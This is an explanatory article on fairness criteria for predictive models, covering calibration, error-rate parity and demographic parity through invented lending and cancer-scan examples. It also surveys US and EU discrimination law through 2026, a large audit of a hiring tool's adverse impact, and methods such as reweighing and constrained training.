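Calibration can't fail in this example, because coins labelled 0.75 have a 75% chance of landing heads in either room. That doesn't prove calibration is necessary, but Hedden argues for it separately. If a score of 0.75 corresponded to different probabilities in the two groups, people using it would be treating individuals differently because of their group. Hedden adds that this reasoning may support only the looser condition that a score correspond to the same probability in both groups, even if that probability differs from the score.

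Calibration can also require a predictor to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that every coin in room A has a bias of 0.1 and every coin in room B has a bias of 0.3. The only calibrated scores are then 0.1 for people in room A and 0.3 for people in room B. Hedden would rather give up the idea that a fair predictor must ignore group membership than give up calibration.

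A single exception, however artificial, refutes the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness, so Hedden's example counts even though rooms are very different from races or sexes. Hedden agrees that society did not construct the rooms, that nobody has oppressed people for being in one, and that being in one doesn't affect a person's coin. Real groups with equal base rates also tend to have more similar distributions of risk than the rooms do. Hedden also gives a version with real behaviour instead of coins, in which a model correctly estimates borrowers' risk of default and the borrowers are sorted into rooms at random. The same gaps can appear. Even if injustice explains why some borrowers are poor risks, the model is not unfair to anyone on the basis of their room.

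This answer counts against the claim that error rates must be equal between any two groups. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that they must be equal between groups with a history of injustice, since neither version of the example contains such groups. Someone who makes the narrower claim has to explain why the history makes unequal error rates unfair. The statistics alone can't explain this, because the rooms, which have no such history, could have the same statistics.

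Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises another reply, from a paper written with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. A coin's label describes only that coin, whereas a credit model estimates an applicant's risk from the records of similar people, so how it treats one person depends on how others behaved. The four researchers hold that these kinds of prediction differ morally, and that a criterion could be unnecessary for coins but necessary for people.

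Others doubt that calibration should have special status. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that we don't regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Calibration also looks more reassuring in the rooms example than it is in practice, because the coin reader knows everyone's true probability and its scores are therefore right for any group we could pick. A lender's scores can be calibrated for groups A and B overall but far too high for people in A who have held the same job for ten years.

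Hedden's conclusion applies only to predictions, and a decision based on a fair prediction can still be unjust. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poorer drivers. A city can keep the charge and cut poorer people's income tax to compensate. Similarly, a government might keep an accurate risk score and change how courts use it, or pay reparations. Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify or abandon a fair algorithm if such remedies are politically impossible. A gap in error rates can also be evidence of unfairness without being unfair itself.

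### Whether unequal error rates are a complaint or a clue

Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argued against equal false positive rates. In one of Long's examples, a teacher grades two sections of a class by the same standard. The sections can still have different error rates because they contain different mixes of students. But a student in the section with the worse rate has no reason to prefer the other section, since the same work would get the same grade there.

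The example of the two towns supports this argument. The lender refuses a repayer with a 60% risk in Easton and would also refuse that person in Weston. If 70 more people applied in Easton, all certain to repay, the false positive rate would fall from 23% to 11%, although the lender would refuse the same 40 people as before. It would be strange if the newcomers had made the lender fairer to those 40.

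The argument is weaker when a model has worse information about one group. In an earlier example, the lender gave everyone in group A a score of 0.50 and everyone in group B a score of 0.20, and both sets of scores were calibrated. With a threshold of 0.30, the lender would refuse all 500 repayers in A and none of the 800 in B. A repayer in A with an excellent credit record would have good reason to prefer the treatment given to someone with the same record in B. The false positive rates of 100% and 0% reveal a problem that a calibration test would miss. Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly, even though fairness does not require equalising them.

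The legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives error rates a larger role. Hellman distinguishes what to believe from what to do. A doctor thought a baby who had been in a house with a bat almost certainly did not have rabies, but recommended rabies shots because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. In both examples, the right action depends on both the probability and how harmful a mistake would be. For Hellman, predictive parity helps people decide what to believe about someone with a given score, while fairness usually concerns how they treat that person.

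Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group, on the view that this ratio reflects how someone has weighed the two errors. If courts convicted white defendants only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but convicted Black defendants when guilt was more likely than not, they would be giving less weight to the wrongful conviction of Black people. In Hellman's invented disease test, a positive result is right about 75% of the time for both groups, the Greens and the Blues. But the test wrongly flags 59% of healthy Greens and misses 9% of sick ones, while it wrongly flags 8% of healthy Blues and misses 58% of sick ones, so the ratios are about 6.5 and 0.14. For COMPAS at ProPublica's threshold, the ratios are 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

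Hellman concedes that this comparison can mislead, for the reason Corbett-Davies and Goel give. The ratio is 1.1 in Easton and 0 in Weston, although the lender weighted the errors the same in both towns. A difference in ratios is therefore a reason to suspect unfairness and investigate. Hellman is most concerned when the group that fares worse has suffered discrimination before.

Hellman and Long disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both reject the idea that a gap in false positive rates proves a model unfair, but they differ over how much a gap should worry us. Hellman thinks it creates a duty to check the data more carefully than usual, even at some expense, and to hesitate before using the model.

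### When accurate scores are not enough

The case for a single threshold assumes that the scores predict the right outcome. In the policing example, the two groups are equally risky, but police arrest 75% of reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 25% in the lightly policed one. Someone with a 40% chance of reoffending therefore has a 30% chance of arrest in the first group and a 10% chance in the second. If a court detains everyone whose predicted chance of arrest is above 20%, it will detain the person from the heavily policed group and release the equally dangerous person from the other. Checking for calibration and a single threshold would not reveal this problem, because the scores are calibrated for arrest and the threshold is the same for everyone.

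Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this objection. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime, because researchers believe these arrests depend less on where police patrol than arrests for minor drug offences do. This helps only if the decision is about violence.

A prediction can be objectionable even if its labels are correct. Suppose that leaving school early really does predict reoffending, and that many Black defendants left early because their schools were bad. A parole board that uses education to predict risk then keeps people in prison partly because the state failed them as children. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. Another of Hellman's examples is a parole board that counts childhood abuse against prisoners because those who were abused reoffend more often.

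A supporter of the single threshold can answer that ignoring a real risk moves the harm to someone else, such as the next victim, who may belong to the same disadvantaged group. Hellman discusses a version of this answer from the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who would judge a criminal justice tool by whether it does minority communities as a whole more good than harm. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that wrongly fails many well-prepared men. Other men who never sat the exam might gain from having less competition for jobs, but that would not make the exam fair to the men who failed. They disagree about whether to compare everyone the tool affects, as Huq does, or only the people it scores, as Hellman does.

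### Flags that punish and flags that help

Chouldechova worked out what unequal error rates do to people when a flag brings a heavier penalty. Suppose a court gives a long sentence to defendants with a high score and a short sentence to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is then

(long sentence − short sentence) × gap in false positive rates

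If the longer sentence were 12 months and the shorter one 2 months, the 21-point gap in COMPAS's false positive rates would give Black defendants who would not reoffend an average of 2.1 more months than their white counterparts. Among defendants who would reoffend, the difference depends on the gap in true positive rates instead, and Black defendants would get about 2 months more than white ones. If the shorter option were no prison, a Black defendant who would not reoffend would be 1.9 times as likely to go to prison as a white defendant who would not reoffend.

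Chouldechova also calculated sentences from ranges modelled on Pennsylvania's guidelines. The calculated sentences were longer on average for Black defendants at every level of offence except the most serious, which had too few cases to tell. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

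For this kind of use, Chouldechova thought giving up predictive parity might be best, at least in some cases. Keeping it while lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to match white defendants' would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, compared with 28% at present.

The formula measures a difference in what happens to people, but that difference isn't enough to establish unfairness. A single threshold on accurate scores would also produce different average sentences if the groups had different distributions of risk. Long and Hedden could accept every figure above and still deny that the score was unfair.

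The same calculation gives a different answer when being flagged leads to help. Some tools, including one that US federal courts use after conviction, are meant partly for deciding who should get support to avoid reoffending. If a high COMPAS score led to a place on a job training scheme, the scheme would reach 72% of the Black defendants who would otherwise reoffend and 52% of the white ones. White defendants would then have grounds for complaint because their false negative rate is higher. Hellman agrees with the legal scholar Sandra Mayson that a higher false positive rate for Black defendants would matter less if a high score led to support instead of jail.

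A flag's label doesn't always show whether it leads to help or a penalty. A scheme called "support" is partly a penalty if it requires people to attend appointments and sends them back to jail for missing one. When a scheme has few places, giving one to a person who doesn't need it may keep out someone who does.

### A procedure for choosing

These arguments suggest five questions to answer before picking a criterion.

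1. **Who bears each error?** If a wrongful flag harms the person flagged, look first at the false positive rate. If a missed flag deprives someone of help, look first at the true positive rate. Other people may bear errors too, such as victims of crime or a lender's shareholders.
2. **How costly is each error?** The ratio of the two costs fixes the threshold for a calibrated score. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, suggest that missing a cancer is far more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, because doctors can follow up a false alarm with another test. For credit cards they reverse the ratio, since refusing people who deserve credit does more social harm than lending to some who can't repay.
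3. **Do we trust the label?** If the recorded outcome misses more cases in one group than another, calibration, predictive parity and equalized odds can all give false reassurance. The US crime figures that Chouldechova cites show police solving 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes, which leaves plenty of room for such differences. The first remedy is a better label. If none exists, the case for demographic parity or for not using the model becomes stronger.
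4. **Are places limited?** If everyone above the threshold can have a loan or a scan, one group's gain need not be another's loss. If not, equalising a rate means taking places from some people to give them to others.
5. **Who should decide?** Choosing a cost ratio is a moral judgement, and a developer has no special authority to make it. Hedden notes that developers are often private companies whose advice to a police department on using their scores is not binding. The organisation that answers for the decisions should set the costs and publish its reasons, after hearing from the people who bear the errors. The tester's job is to show what each option would do.

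#### The lender

A wrongful refusal harms an applicant who would have repaid and costs the lender some profit. A default costs the lender more and leaves the borrower with debts and a damaged credit record. Suppose the lender can fund every applicant it approves and assigns a cost of $7,000 to a default and $3,000 to a wrongful refusal. Its threshold for approval is then a 0.30 probability of default.

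At this threshold, the lender's calibrated scores give equal error rates in groups A and B. Long, Hellman, and Corbett-Davies and Goel would have little to disagree about, provided that the scores are as accurate as possible and the label is sound. Predictive parity fails, but that matters less here because the flag's only use is to refuse loans. Demographic parity also fails, because the lender refuses 50% of group A and 32% of group B. That gap would matter to someone who distrusts the default records or wants both groups to get loans at the same rate.

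If the two errors cost the same, the threshold rises to 0.50 and the agreement ends. The lender then wrongly refuses 20% of repayers in A and 2% in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument supports keeping this threshold, since every refused applicant has a risk of 80%. Someone who puts equalized odds first would object that repayers in A are ten times as likely to be refused as those in B. Hellman would ask why half of group A's applicants default. If earlier lenders kept these applicants' parents from owning homes, leaving the applicants without savings, refusing them a loan compounds that injustice. Hedden might answer that grants or cheaper public loans would be a better remedy than changing the score. But a lender can't provide those by itself, and it may have to choose before any government provides them.

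People can also disagree about how bad each error is. If a wrongful refusal were ten times as bad as a default, as Wu and colleagues' view of credit cards implies, the threshold would be 10/11, or 0.91. The lender would then approve everyone, because its highest score is 0.80, and there would be no gap between the groups on any criterion. But it would go bankrupt if half of group A defaulted on large loans. Disagreement about how bad the errors are can therefore change more decisions than disagreement about fairness criteria.

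Whatever the lender chooses, it should check its scores by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

#### A cancer scan

Suppose a hospital uses a calibrated score to choose patients for a follow-up scan. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the numbers at each level of risk are as follows.

| Risk of cancer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | 200 |
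| 1% | 800 | 700 |

This makes 48 cancers among the men and 47 among the women. Flagged patients get help, so patients whose cancer the model misses have the most to lose. If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless scan, the threshold is 0.05, and the hospital should scan 200 men and 300 women. It would find 83% of the men's cancers and 85% of the women's. The positive predictive values would be 20% for men and 13% for women, but few people would mind that gap when a false alarm leads only to an extra scan.

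The hospital should check the label first. If it records diagnosed cancers, and doctors have tended to test women less readily than men with the same symptoms, some women's cancers will be missing from the data and women's scores will be too low. The hospital could look for missed cancers by scanning a random sample of low-scoring patients of both sexes.

Now suppose the hospital can afford only 300 scans. If it scans the patients at highest risk, it will scan 200 men and 100 women and find 60 cancers. That is 83% of the men's cancers but only 43% of the women's. To equalise those rates, the hospital would have to scan about 135 men and 165 women. It would find about 56% of the cancers in each group, but only 53 or 54 cancers in total.

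A doctor who wants to find as many cancers as possible will choose the first plan, which gives every patient with a 20% risk a scan. A patient group might prefer the second, because a woman with cancer should have the same chance of a scan as a man with cancer. The group's case is stronger if women's risks look lower only because researchers have studied their symptoms less, so that the model can't tell which of the 200 women at 10% are really at high risk. Better data could then help women without taking scans from men. The doctor can still object that, until those data exist, the second plan would miss cancer in six or seven more patients. The hospital could almost resolve this disagreement by adding 200 scans, but not by producing more statistics about the existing scores.

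## What discrimination law measures and what it forbids

Even after a lender has weighed the consequences of each error, discrimination law may restrict how it acts on the result. US law forbids some ways of treating groups differently and makes some unequal results legally risky. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more than another without enough justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

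### How a disparate-impact claim works

The US Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. Black applicants met these requirements less often, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to job performance. The idea later spread to housing and credit (Greenberg Traurig, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*). In 1991, Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

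*DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) outlines the three traditional stages of a Title VII claim. First, the plaintiff shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff then has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

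The first stage usually involves comparing how many people in each group got the job, which is close to a test of demographic parity. An employer defending a model at the second stage needs evidence that the model's scores predict something the job requires. No stage requires equal error rates or equal positive predictive values, though a lawyer could offer either as evidence.

### The four-fifths rule

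The usual test for the first stage comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

The guidelines concern employment, so a lender would use the rule only by analogy. The invented lender's approval rates of 50% and 68% give a ratio of 0.74, which is below the line even though its error rates are equal. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain that the disparity must also be statistically significant. Their test divides the difference in selection rates by its standard error, calculated from the two groups' pooled rate, and requires a result of at least 1.96. The lender's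 pooled approval rate is 59%, so the result is

(0.68 − 0.50) / √(0.59 × 0.41 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) = 8.2

The next table compares the lender's present policy with four others.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Ratio | Approved borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present threshold of 0.30 | 500 | 680 | 0.74 | 140 |
| Threshold of 0.50 | 500 | 920 | 0.54 | 236 |
| Perfect prediction | 500 | 800 | 0.63 | 0 |
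| Present threshold, plus a random 19% of everyone flagged | 595 | 741 | 0.80 | 246 |
| Present threshold, plus 44 people flagged in A, picked at random | 544 | 680 | 0.80 | 175 |

Like demographic parity, the rule ignores who would have repaid, so even a perfect predictor would fail it, and its ratio would be lower than the present model's. A low ratio therefore can't show that a model is inaccurate, or that it treats repayers in one group more harshly than those in another. The ratio also describes whole groups, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that such measures cannot explain any single decision.

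### Why the lender can't simply adjust by group

The last two policies in the table both reach 0.80. Picking 44 extra people from group A adds 35 defaults, while the policy that ignores group membership adds 106. But the policy that adds fewer defaults chooses people by their group, which is very likely disparate treatment if the groups are races.

In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and, in the same act, barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ended race norming, in which test administrators reported each candidate's rank within their own racial group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on the basis of race or sex, among other things. A corrective method that sets a separate threshold for each group may therefore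 be unlawful even when it makes the error rates more equal.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how the prohibitions on disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. The city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to decide which firefighters to promote. On the captain exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic firefighters sued, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the city had committed disparate treatment. The Court held that an employer could discard results for that reason only if it had strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that a large statistical disparity was not enough by itself.

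The search for a less discriminatory alternative, by contrast, gives an organisation a reason to look for a model that is about as accurate but has a smaller disparity. But if retraining cut the lender's 18-point gap by 20%, about the spread that Hays and colleagues often found between similarly accurate models, the ratio would rise only to about 0.78 with the same total number of approvals. The lender would need better data or a different kind of model to reach the threshold without using group membership in its decisions.

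To compare the candidate models, someone still has to know which group each person belongs to. The majority in *Ricci* accepted that, while designing a test, an employer may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. Choosing a model before using it on anyone looks similar, but it is unsettled how far this permission extends to machine learning. The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued New Jersey, arguing that the state's disparate-impact rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars, according to *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

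### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires an independent audit of certain automated hiring tools and a public summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection rates and their ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category scoring above the sample's median instead of a selection rate. If 45% of women and 55% of men score above it, the ratio is 0.82.

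The city sets no pass mark. The audit also uses no information about who would have done the job well, so it can't measure true positive rates or predictive parity. In effect, the law requires employers to publish how far a tool is from demographic parity.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026) cites a study of 391 employers in which 5% had posted an audit report. Of the posted audits, 96% gave ratios above 0.80, but those figures can't show how tools without posted audits perform. As Bommasani and colleagues note, employers have discretion over whether they consider themselves covered, which gives an employer with a bad result a reason to decide that it isn't covered.

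The city also lets a vendor give the auditor historical data from several employers. As Bommasani and colleagues read the official worked example, the auditor merges all these data before calculating the ratios. Federal guidelines assess adverse impact for each job, so an audit of merged data may not measure what the guidelines assess.

### A tool that passed in total but failed by position

The same researchers measured how much merging can hide. They obtained records from December 2018 to December 2022 of 4.2 million applications, made by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The records came from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. Applicants played 12 or 16 games intended to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current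 employees in the role from that of random people in its database.

The tool recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The researchers treated everyone else as rejected, because positions attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to consider people the tool had not recommended. They then calculated the four-fifths ratio for all positions together and separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

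| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions with enough data | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Share of those positions with adverse impact | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Every group passes in the merged data, but when each position is analyzed separately, the tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants in about one in ten positions. The last row uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, the shares are 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants.

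The affected positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. Stanford University (2026) announced these percentages as shares of applicants, but the study's shares of applicants are higher, at 31% and 19%. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in each affected position, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have advanced.

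Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suggested in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that a model might select too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. Judging by the table, this seems to be only part of what happened. White applicants suffered adverse impact in just 0.5% of positions, so milder gaps probably diluted the severe ones more than equally severe gaps in the other direction cancelled them.

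Nobody knows what caused the disparities. The games contain no names or addresses, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before clients use it. The true number of affected positions may be larger, because about 60% of applicants reported no race and fewer than half of the positions had enough data to test for disparities affecting Black applicants.

These findings bear only on the first stage of a disparate-impact claim. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell which applicants would have been good at the jobs, so they could not calculate true positive rates or judge whether the models served a business need. They also could not determine whether pymetrics could have built less discriminatory models at a similar cost. They recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position, and Bana advises employers to write this into their contracts with vendors.

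The study also found a harm that discrimination law may miss. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. These people need not share a race or sex, so comparing protected groups might not reveal the problem.

*Applied and Filtered* found a similar contrast at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an audit of final hiring alone would have missed two disparities: the ratio for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs was 0.786, and salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

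### US federal policy since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directs all agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Trump argues that the liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination when groups have different outcomes, and so pushes businesses into racial balancing.

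This overstates the traditional test, since an employer could defend a disparity by showing a business need. But the pressure is real. New Haven gave in to it, and the invented lender's cheapest way to reach a ratio of 0.80 was to pick borrowers by group. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law on other grounds. She argues that the law makes employers show that a screening tool measures what the job requires, which matters more when nobody can explain why the tool rejects people.

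An executive order can't repeal a statute, so Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provisions, but agencies have changed how they interpret and enforce the law.

**Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule in April 2026 under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act no longer covers disparate impact, also called the "effects test". NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the deleted provision to 1977. The ban on disparate treatment remains, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* notes. Advocacy groups and private companies sued but did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on 21 July. Consumer Finance Monitor expects briefing to continue into January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second lawsuit on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued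 Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015. If the invented lender offers mortgages, its 0.74 ratio could still support a federal disparate-impact claim. The CFPB's position is that the ratio could not support one if the lender offers credit cards or unsecured personal loans. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that state laws still apply to both kinds of lending.

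In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office would presume that practices such as aptitude tests are related to the job, and would require any alternative a plaintiff proposes to be equally effective. The EEOC has since moved to withdraw the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Ogletree, an employment law firm, cites a timetable in which final action comes in November 2026 and the withdrawal takes effect in January 2027.

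Withdrawal would remove the best-known numerical threshold but leave the underlying law in place. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that it can issue binding Title VII regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Workers can also bring their own claims. HRD reports that the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that a rejected job seeker began in 2023, has ruled that a vendor of screening software can count as an employer under federal discrimination law.

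The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. So for now, private plaintiffs and states are the most likely to bring a case over unequal results.

### State laws

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI. It would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

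The Colorado act's remaining duties begin on 1 January 2027 and mostly concern information and appeals, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Developers must document a tool's intended uses, the categories of data they trained it on and its known limitations. People who are refused a loan or a job with the tool's help can get a plain explanation within 30 days, correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider. The summary mentions no comparison between groups. Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply, and the act sets out how courts should divide fault between the developer and the organisation using the tool.

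New Jersey, by contrast, has adopted the disparate-impact rule that the mortgage lenders are challenging. Trump's order also directed the Attorney General to examine whether federal law overrides such state rules, so a lender that operates in several states can't assume the current differences will last.

### The European Union

EU law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. EU legislation sets no general numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule.

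The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for developers of high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and for assessing creditworthiness. Under Article 10, developers must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also document the metrics they use to assess potentially discriminatory effects, but the Act lets them choose which metrics to use, so they could report equal error rates, equal flag rates or calibration by group.

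Calculating any of these by ethnicity requires data on people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The 2024 text lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Applicants still don't have to disclose their ethnicity, so the problem of missing labels remains.

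Some organisations that use high-risk systems, including lenders that score individuals, must also assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights and identify the groups affected. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that the Act only encourages these organisations to involve those groups "where appropriate".

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

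European standards bodies are drafting prEN 18283, a standard on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. Once the European Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A draft gives no such protection, so a developer preparing for 2027 still has to choose a fairness criterion and document why.

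## Reducing a disparity through the data, the training or the thresholds

A developer who has chosen a fairness criterion can try to meet it by changing the data before training (pre-processing), changing how the model learns (in-processing) or changing the thresholds afterwards (post-processing). Ferrara gives the usual account, in which changing the data works with any kind of model but can destroy useful patterns, changing the training gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and changing the thresholds avoids retraining. A large experiment has cast doubt on whether changing the training gives the best trade-off.

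### Reweighing the data

Deleting the protected attribute from the data can leave a large disparity in the predictions. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained decision trees with and without the attribute. On US census data, the trees predicted a high income more often for men than for women, by 16.5 percentage points when the data included sex and by 16.7 points when they didn't. Other columns, such as whether someone is a husband or a wife, still revealed a person's sex. On Dutch census data, where the task was to predict who had a prestigious job, deleting sex cut the gap from 34.9 to 17.9 points.

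Reweighing keeps every record and changes how much it counts in training. Each person gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The numerator is the share of people who would have this combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Half of the invented lender's applicants are in group A and 35% of all applicants default, so 17.5% of applicants would be defaulters from A if group and default were unrelated. The actual share is 25%, so their weight is 17.5/25 = 0.7.

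| | Actual number | Number if group and default were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, defaulters | 500 | 350 | 0.70 |
| Group A, repayers | 500 | 650 | 1.30 |
| Group B, defaulters | 200 | 350 | 1.75 |
| Group B, repayers | 800 | 650 | 0.81 |

With these weights, both groups have a default rate of 35%. The training algorithm multiplies the penalty for each mistake by the person's weight, so it penalises missing a defaulter in B 2.5 times as heavily as missing one in A. For algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders duplicate some records and drop others until each of the four categories has the right size. They also tried changing the labels, which for the lender would mean relabelling 150 of A's defaulters as repayers and 150 of B's repayers as defaulters, starting with borderline cases.

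Reweighing targets demographic parity. The developer needs the group and outcome of everyone in the training data and has to retrain the model once, but nobody needs to know the group of a new applicant.

The method doesn't guarantee equal flag rates, though, because it only balances the labels. Suppose the lender's model doesn't take group as an input and distinguishes four kinds of record, with the calibrated scores of 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 used earlier. Retraining on the weighted data changes those scores to 0.73, 0.59, 0.13 and 0.10. At a threshold of 0.50, the old model flags 50% of group A and 8% of group B. The new model also flags the people who used to score 0.40, all of whom are in B, so B's flag rate rises to 32% and the gap falls from 42 points to 18. At a threshold of 0.30, both models flag the same people, so the gap is 18 points with either one.

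The new scores are also wrong as probabilities, since only 40% of the people who now score 0.59 will default. Whether that matters depends on whether the labels reflect prejudice. Kamiran and Calders were thinking of data such as an employment bureau's records of whom companies hired, where the companies had favoured white men. Correcting for that prejudice makes sense. But the lender's labels record real defaults, and reweighing trains the model as if both groups defaulted equally often, when in fact they don't.

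In their experiments, changing borderline cases gave the best results. On the US census data, a decision tree's gap fell from 16.5 to 3.3 points, and its accuracy from 86% to 84%, when resampling duplicated and dropped borderline records first. Reweighing kept accuracy high but gave a worse trade-off overall.

### Putting the constraint into the training

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, start from the criterion itself. For demographic parity, they look for the model with the lowest error rate that satisfies

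|flag rate in group g − overall flag rate| ≤ ε, for every group g

where ε is the tolerance. For equalized odds, the same comparison applies separately to people with the outcome and people without it. Predictive parity and calibration don't fit this form, because they concern the people who receive a particular flag or score, and those people change whenever the model does.

Ordinary training algorithms can't enforce a limit on a whole group's flag rate, but many can apply a different penalty to each person's mistakes. The method converts the limit into such penalties by assigning a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each way of breaking the constraint. For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, these weights reduce to one number, δ. An ordinary mistake adds 1 to the total penalty, flagging anyone in group A adds an extra δ, and flagging anyone in group B subtracts δ.

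1. Train a model with δ at zero.
2. Measure the flag rates. If A's is too high, raise δ. If the gap is within the tolerance, lower δ again.
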